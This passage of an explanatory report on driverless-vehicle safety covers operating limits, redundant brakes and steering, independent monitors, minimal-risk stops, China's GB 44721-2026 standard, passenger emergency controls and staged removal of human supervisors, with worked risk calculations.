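Without a human fallback, exposure is r × h, the rate of failures multiplied by the chance that each one injures somebody. Designers can reduce r by preventing failures, and h by limiting the harm they cause. They can also add an automatic safeguard that catches some failures, as the driver used to, which restores the factor (1 − c). All of these measures have drawbacks, and most create new ways to fail.

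### Operating limits

Companies can prevent some failures by keeping a system out of situations it handles badly. Suppose 10% of a car's miles are in heavy rain and produce 60% of its failures. If the company stops driving in heavy rain, it keeps 90% of the miles but only 40% of the failures, so the failure rate per mile falls by more than half without any improvement to the car.

A limit protects passengers only if the system enforces it. A draft revision of China's road traffic law would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from switching on the automation outside its limits, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide that warns it is not authoritative. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI in infrastructure such as road traffic control and electricity supply. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the Act's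 oversight measures include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

Blocking activation isn't enough if conditions change during the trip. When rain starts, the car has to detect it and then stop or leave the area, so a tighter limit can mean more stops. A limit also can't keep a car out of places it doesn't recognise, such as the closed construction zones that led to California's freeway order. Passengers who can't get a ride in the rain may travel in human-driven cars instead, which could be more dangerous.

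### Duplicated parts and shared causes

Duplicating parts can also reduce r, because one failure then no longer disables a whole function. How much this helps depends on what the duplicates have in common.

| Function | Possible duplicate | What could still defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A radar as well as a camera | An error in the software that combines their data |
| Computing | A second computer | The same bug on both |
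| Braking | A second brake unit | Ice on the road |
| Steering | Steering on both axles | A design error in both steering units |
| Power | A second battery | A short circuit in wiring they share |

Suppose a car has two brake channels and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million uses (0.001 × 0.001). Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector. Then:

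chance that both fail = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about one in 20,000, or 51 times the result of the simple multiplication. Shared causes account for 98% of these double failures. Adding a third channel that the same water could disable would reduce the total by less than 2%, but cutting the shared portion from 5% to 1% would reduce it by 78%. Making two channels more different, with separate wiring or different technology, is therefore often better than adding a third copy.

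Different kinds of parts are harder to combine than identical ones. A radar works in low sun that dazzles a camera, but it can't detect a traffic light's color. If two sensors give conflicting readings, the car needs a way to determine which is right, and it may have to slow down or stop if it can't tell. Duplication also adds cost, weight and more faults to repair. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, at least one fails in about one use in 500.

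*A Pragmatic Approach to Safe Operation for Driverless Shuttles During Development* (Strauß, Pinke and colleagues) describes a prototype shuttle, built by the car-parts maker Continental, that could reach 30 km/h. It had two brake systems, steering on both axles and duplicate batteries. The two steering systems had the same design, so a design error could have affected both.

The spare brake needed regular self-tests, because otherwise it could fail unnoticed and stay broken until the main brake failed too. If a spare fails on average once in 10,000 hours and nobody tests it, the chance that it has failed by 2,000 hours is 18%. With a reliable test at the start of every one-hour trip, the chance that it has failed by the time it is needed averages about one in 20,000.

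A spare brake also has to be stronger than the brake it replaces, because the vehicle keeps moving while the system detects the failure. In an example from Strauß and colleagues, normal braking reaches 3.5 m/s² and the spare should reach at least 5 m/s². From 30 km/h, a vehicle stops in about 9.9 metres with the normal brake and 6.9 metres with the spare. The three-metre difference gives the system 0.36 seconds to detect the failure and build up pressure in the spare. The harder stop could knock over standing passengers. To protect them, the developers had limited the shuttle's acceleration to 3.5 m/s².

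### Fail-safe and fail-operational systems

A fail-safe system goes straight to a safe state after a fault, usually by stopping or switching off. A lift does this when its brake grips after a power cut. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, perhaps less well, for long enough to reach a safe state. An aircraft's flight controls have to do this because it can't stop in the air.

Whether an automated system can safely switch itself off after a fault depends on who is available to take over. *Functional Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (Martin, Tschabuschnig and colleagues, 2017) lists the safe state for each level of automation. In assisted and partly automated driving, the safe state is the driver taking full control. Lane centring that switches itself off is therefore fail-safe only while somebody is ready to steer. In fully automated driving, the system has to reach a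 safe state by itself, so it needs working steering, brakes, power and computing after the first fault.

Continental's shuttle combined both approaches. It could still drive after losing one of its two 48-volt supplies, but the developers chose to have it brake moderately to a stop. They did not duplicate the control computer, so if it failed, the brake system triggered an emergency stop by itself. They accepted this for a slow prototype on ordinary city roads, but a car on a motorway bend would need something to keep steering it until it stopped.

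A fail-operational system costs more because its backup has to do more. It also tempts a company to keep a damaged vehicle in service. Once one of two channels has failed, the next failure can disable the function, so the car should make at most a short, planned journey to a safe place before being repaired.

### Independent monitors

An independent monitor checks the automation and can overrule it, so it does some of the work of a supervising driver. The shuttle had one for a particularly dangerous failure, in which the steering turns without a command:

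1. The monitor measures the actual steering angle and checks that the steering sensors are sending valid data.
2. It compares that angle with the one the automation requested.
3. If the data are invalid or the angles differ too much, it commands a full stop.

No person could reliably do this in time. Strauß and colleagues calculated that uncommanded steering could move the shuttle 1.5 metres sideways in 0.7 seconds, and that even immediate emergency braking could not then prevent a crash. They therefore also limited how quickly the steering angle could change, and added a check on that limit. Slower steering gives the monitor time to act, much as the steering limit does on the German roadworks vehicle.

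A monitor that compares requested and actual steering angles can't detect a bad decision. If the software mistakenly plans a path through a cyclist and the steering follows it exactly, the angles match. Catching that mistake requires a second system that senses the road independently, such as an emergency brake with its own radar. The monitor also has to keep its power, data and connection to the brakes when the automation fails. The backward-running detector in Yokohama did not meet this condition because it depended on the same wires as the motors.

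Sharma and Pursiainen cite an ISO report that discusses surrounding AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. A simple rule, such as a maximum speed near people, is easier to verify than a neural network. But the rule may stop a vehicle when the AI has correctly determined that it can proceed.

False alarms can cancel out a monitor's benefit. Suppose a driverless car has ten failures per million miles, and each uncaught failure has a 10% chance of injuring someone. Suppose also that one in 1,000 unnecessary emergency stops causes an injury, for example when another car hits the vehicle from behind.

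| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms per million miles | Injuries from missed failures | Injuries from false alarms | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderately sensitive | 90% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Very sensitive | 95% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

The very sensitive monitor catches the most failures but leaves people slightly worse off than they would be without one. Uber had the opposite problem in 2018, when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, which left too little time to stop. A company therefore has to measure both missed failures and false alarms, but Strauß and colleagues give neither rate for the shuttle.

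Matching the response to the danger can reduce the harm from false alarms. The shuttle made a full stop when the steering did not match its command, but only a soft stop when two readings of its power supply differed. A soft stop is less likely to hurt passengers during a false alarm, but it takes longer, which is a drawback when the danger is real.

### Lower speeds

Driving more slowly can prevent a collision or make it less severe, which reduces h. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 20 mph, the car stops after about 10 metres. At 30 mph, it needs nearly 20 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 18 mph.

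Strauß and colleagues reduced the shuttle's speed beside parked vehicles, which could hide pedestrians from both its sensors and the safety operator. A limit that applies only there adds less travel time than a lower speed everywhere. Slowing from 30 mph to 20 mph for an entire six-mile trip would lengthen it from 12 minutes to 18. The lowest speed also isn't always the safest, because a slow car on a fast road creates a hazard for the traffic behind it.

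### Stopping in the lane or reaching the shoulder

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it needs an automatic way to reach a minimal risk condition. First it has to detect the problem and determine which of its sensors, brakes and steering systems still work. Then it chooses a stopping place it can reach with them, turns on its hazard lights, and drives there. Once it has stopped, it has to stay still and call for help.

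Strauß and colleagues vary the stopping manoeuvre with speed. Below 15 km/h, a shuttle can brake without steering. At city speeds of up to 70 km/h, it can stop in its lane by following a preset steering and braking profile. At higher speeds, and on highways or rural roads, it should stop in the emergency lane. This is much harder for the car, because it may have to change lanes with damaged equipment.

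The best place to stop depends on how long the car will be there. The table extends the earlier example of a car stopped in a live lane, assuming that the risk on the shoulder is a tenth as high.

| Length of stop | Chance of being hit in the lane | Chance of being hit on the shoulder | Shoulder is safer if the chance of crashing on the way is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
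| 15 minutes | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 440 |
| 2 hours | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 56 |

A car that has lost only its network connection can probably change lanes safely enough that the shoulder is the better choice in every row. If the car has lost the sensors on the side facing the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be safer, especially if help will arrive soon. A rule to always stop immediately, or to always reach the shoulder, would be wrong in some of these cases.

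Faster recovery also reduces the risk. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that Shanghai's new testing rules require companies to send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. To comply, a company needs crews near its cars and enough of them to respond when one failure strands many cars at once.

### China's standard for lost connections

The Wuhan stoppage showed why a car needs a plan for losing its connection. China's GB 44721-2026, issued on 30 July 2026 and effective from 1 July 2027, is the country's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and applies to passenger and goods vehicles, but excludes automated parking.

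The draft of China's mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 automated driving was open for comment for one week from 17 June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). It required the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and not leave the problem to remote staff, according to ifeng's July article on the Wuhan stoppage. The final text was public by 31 August. 电子技术应用ChinaAET's *图解我国L3/L4自动驾驶强制国标！* (2026) lists remote assistance among the standard's requirements for level 4 but doesn't quote the clause, so the final wording may differ from the draft.

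In Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026), Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, said that a level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. A level 4 car cannot rely on a driver inside it and should aim for a safe area away from traffic, which Sun described as a stricter requirement. A level 4 car that stopped in a fast lane only because it had lost its connection would not achieve that aim.

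A disconnected car that keeps driving to find a safe area can't receive advice or an order to stop. It therefore needs enough computing power, map data and working sensors on board to finish the manoeuvre, and a limit on how far it may travel while searching.

The draft let manufacturers choose how to provide this protection. The self-published commentary *L3L4自动驾驶新国标，可能不是你想的那样，三句话给你讲明白* (图说汽车, 2026) notes that the draft named no sensor type and did not require duplicated sensing. Manufacturers did need a suitable strategy for deteriorating sensors, such as slowing down or disabling the automation. This flexibility allows cheaper or better designs, but inspectors then have to judge whether manufacturers' claims about independent failures are realistic.

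For level 3 cars, the standard relies partly on the user. Sun said that the car must check whether the driver is in the seat and belted, and use at least two signs, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, to judge whether they can take over. Each assessment can last up to 30 seconds. The automotive engineer Xiong Lu explained in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026) that the car must also give the driver 10 seconds to take over. That is slightly longer than the nearly nine seconds that Liang and colleagues found in earlier recommendations. But a driver who falls asleep early in an assessment could go undetected for longer than the takeover period.

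The standard requires the automation to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive driver. Xiong also described a target of about one crash per 10,000 hours, which he called the ordinary rate for cars. At an average of 20 mph, this is five crashes per million miles, somewhat above the human rate in the IIHS study and about four times Waymo's, although the definitions of a crash may not match. The attentive-driver requirement should be stricter than this target, because the ordinary rate includes inattentive drivers.

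The new UN rules set a similar benchmark. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), the Chinese standard matches the UN's core technical requirements, but it sets more detailed requirements for each level and uses standardised test scenarios. Third-party laboratories have to test the system on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Sun said the scenarios include electric bicycles, which are common on Chinese roads.

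The EU's existing safety requirements for fully automated vehicles should also cover a lost connection wherever a vehicle depends on one. The US relies more on voluntary guidance. For example, AVSC (2023), an industry consortium, describes a system that can request remote assistance and that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed the system's abilities. China's standard, by contrast, will be mandatory once it takes effect.

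### Passengers' means to stop, leave and call for help

A passenger can catch some failures the car misses, such as smoke in the cabin or a coat caught in a door. In the fleet that Correa-Jullian and colleagues modelled, pressing the emergency stop brings the car to a stable stop and connects the passenger to staff, who can let the trip continue if the passenger confirms that all is well, or keep the car stopped and call the emergency services. After an incident, the car turns on its hazard lights, unlocks its doors and disconnects its main battery. Staff stay in contact with the passenger if possible and send a recovery team or another car.

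Continental's shuttle had two emergency buttons, and two separate computers read each one. A constant 8 volts ran through the button circuit, and the shuttle stopped if the voltage fell below 5 or rose above 11. Many wiring faults would therefore stop the vehicle, unlike the unnoticed break in Yokohama. However, a loose connection can also stop a shuttle that is otherwise working.

The doors also had to change. They came from buses and were designed to stay closed after a failure, which is reasonable in a bus with several exits. The shuttle had no other exit, so the developers added an emergency button that disabled the door system. Pressing it while the shuttle was moving triggered a soft stop. The button allowed passengers to escape a fire, but it also allowed them to step into traffic.

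This research does not show that the controls work for everyone. Correa-Jullian and colleagues modelled a fleet rather than testing its controls. Strauß and colleagues report no trials with children, disabled people or sleeping passengers, and they warn that even a trained safety operator who is standing may be unable to reach the button during violent braking or swerving. A small child or someone with limited movement could find it even harder.

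A sleeping passenger catches almost no failures until something wakes them. A deaf passenger may not be able to use a voice call, and a blind passenger may not find a button on a touchscreen. Unlocking the door may not help a wheelchair user if the ramp has lost power. The car should therefore be safe without any action from the passenger, and any controls should be an extra safeguard that people can use by touch, sight or sound.

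Companies could test whether people from each group can stop a car, open the door and reach a member of staff, including after being woken. Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If all 30 people in a group succeeded, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Testing with children would require careful supervision. Some passengers could press the stop button by accident or as a joke, so the car has to respond safely in traffic.

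A control for calling help is of little use when the service it connects to is overloaded or disconnected. In Wuhan, a passenger stranded on an elevated road could not get effective help through either the emergency button or the phone on the rear-seat screen, according to ifeng's July article. A call system needs its own backup connection, enough staff for a fleet-wide failure, and instructions that the car can give without a network.

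### Withdrawing supervision in stages

Withdrawing supervision in stages limits how many people a mistaken safety estimate can affect. Each stage removes a different safeguard, so the company needs evidence about the failures that this safeguard has been catching. One possible sequence for a robotaxi fleet would be:

| Stage | Safeguard that the company removes | Evidence it should have first |
|---|---|---|
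| An attendant with a stop button replaces the safety driver | Somebody who can steer and brake | Simulations of every takeover, showing what the car would have done alone |
| One remote supervisor per car replaces the attendant | Somebody who can smell smoke or help a passenger out | Tests of passenger controls, automatic fault detection and stopping without a connection |
| Each supervisor covers several cars | Undivided attention | Drills in which several cars need help at once |
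| The fleet expands | The small number of people a shared fault can reach | Tests of blackouts, lost networks and bad updates affecting many cars |

A good record with a safety driver is not enough evidence for the first stage. In the earlier invented example, the driverless car was as safe as the supervised one at 1.5 failures per million miles. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, the company would need two million miles in which simulations and recordings revealed no failures, including any the driver missed. With one failure, it would need about 3.2 million.

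In a 2023 technical scheme, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization and two other city authorities set requirements for cars that have completed tests with a safety driver and are applying to test without one. These cover how a car recognises failures, responds safely and reaches a minimal risk condition. A consultation draft of the city's 2026 measures varied the rules by level of automation, road risk and stage of deployment.

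The final measures took effect on 30 October 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that they require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for up to three cars with approval, and require companies to suspend operations after certain serious crashes. Waymo has many more cars per remote agent, but the ratios aren't comparable because its agents don't supervise particular cars.

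Added supervisors may still miss failures. A person watching three cars on screens has less time for each and misses sounds and movements. The company should therefore measure how often a remote supervisor catches failures before relying on one. If the rate is low, keeping the supervisor for another six months adds cost and delay but little protection.

Keeping safety drivers is worse for passengers if the car would already be safer without them, because the drivers can still make mistakes and fewer cars can operate. Removing them too early exposes passengers and bystanders to injury until the company discovers its error. Starting with a small fleet on easy roads limits that harm, but good results there don't justify moving straight to a large fleet on motorways.

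A company should also be able to reverse each stage. If a serious new fault appears, the company can bring back attendants, reduce speeds or suspend part of the service while engineers correct it. This requires trained staff who are still available, as Yokohama found when it had too few drivers to run a full timetable. Keeping these staff in reserve is expensive, and they lose skill if they rarely practise.

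Human supervision can end for some tasks before others. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest leaving millisecond adjustments on a power grid to automation, because people are too slow to make them, while requiring human approval to reconfigure the grid or restore service. They support the proposal with an argument rather than an experiment, but the same division could work in a robotaxi fleet. The car would brake by itself in an emergency, and a person would decide whether it was fit to carry passengers again.
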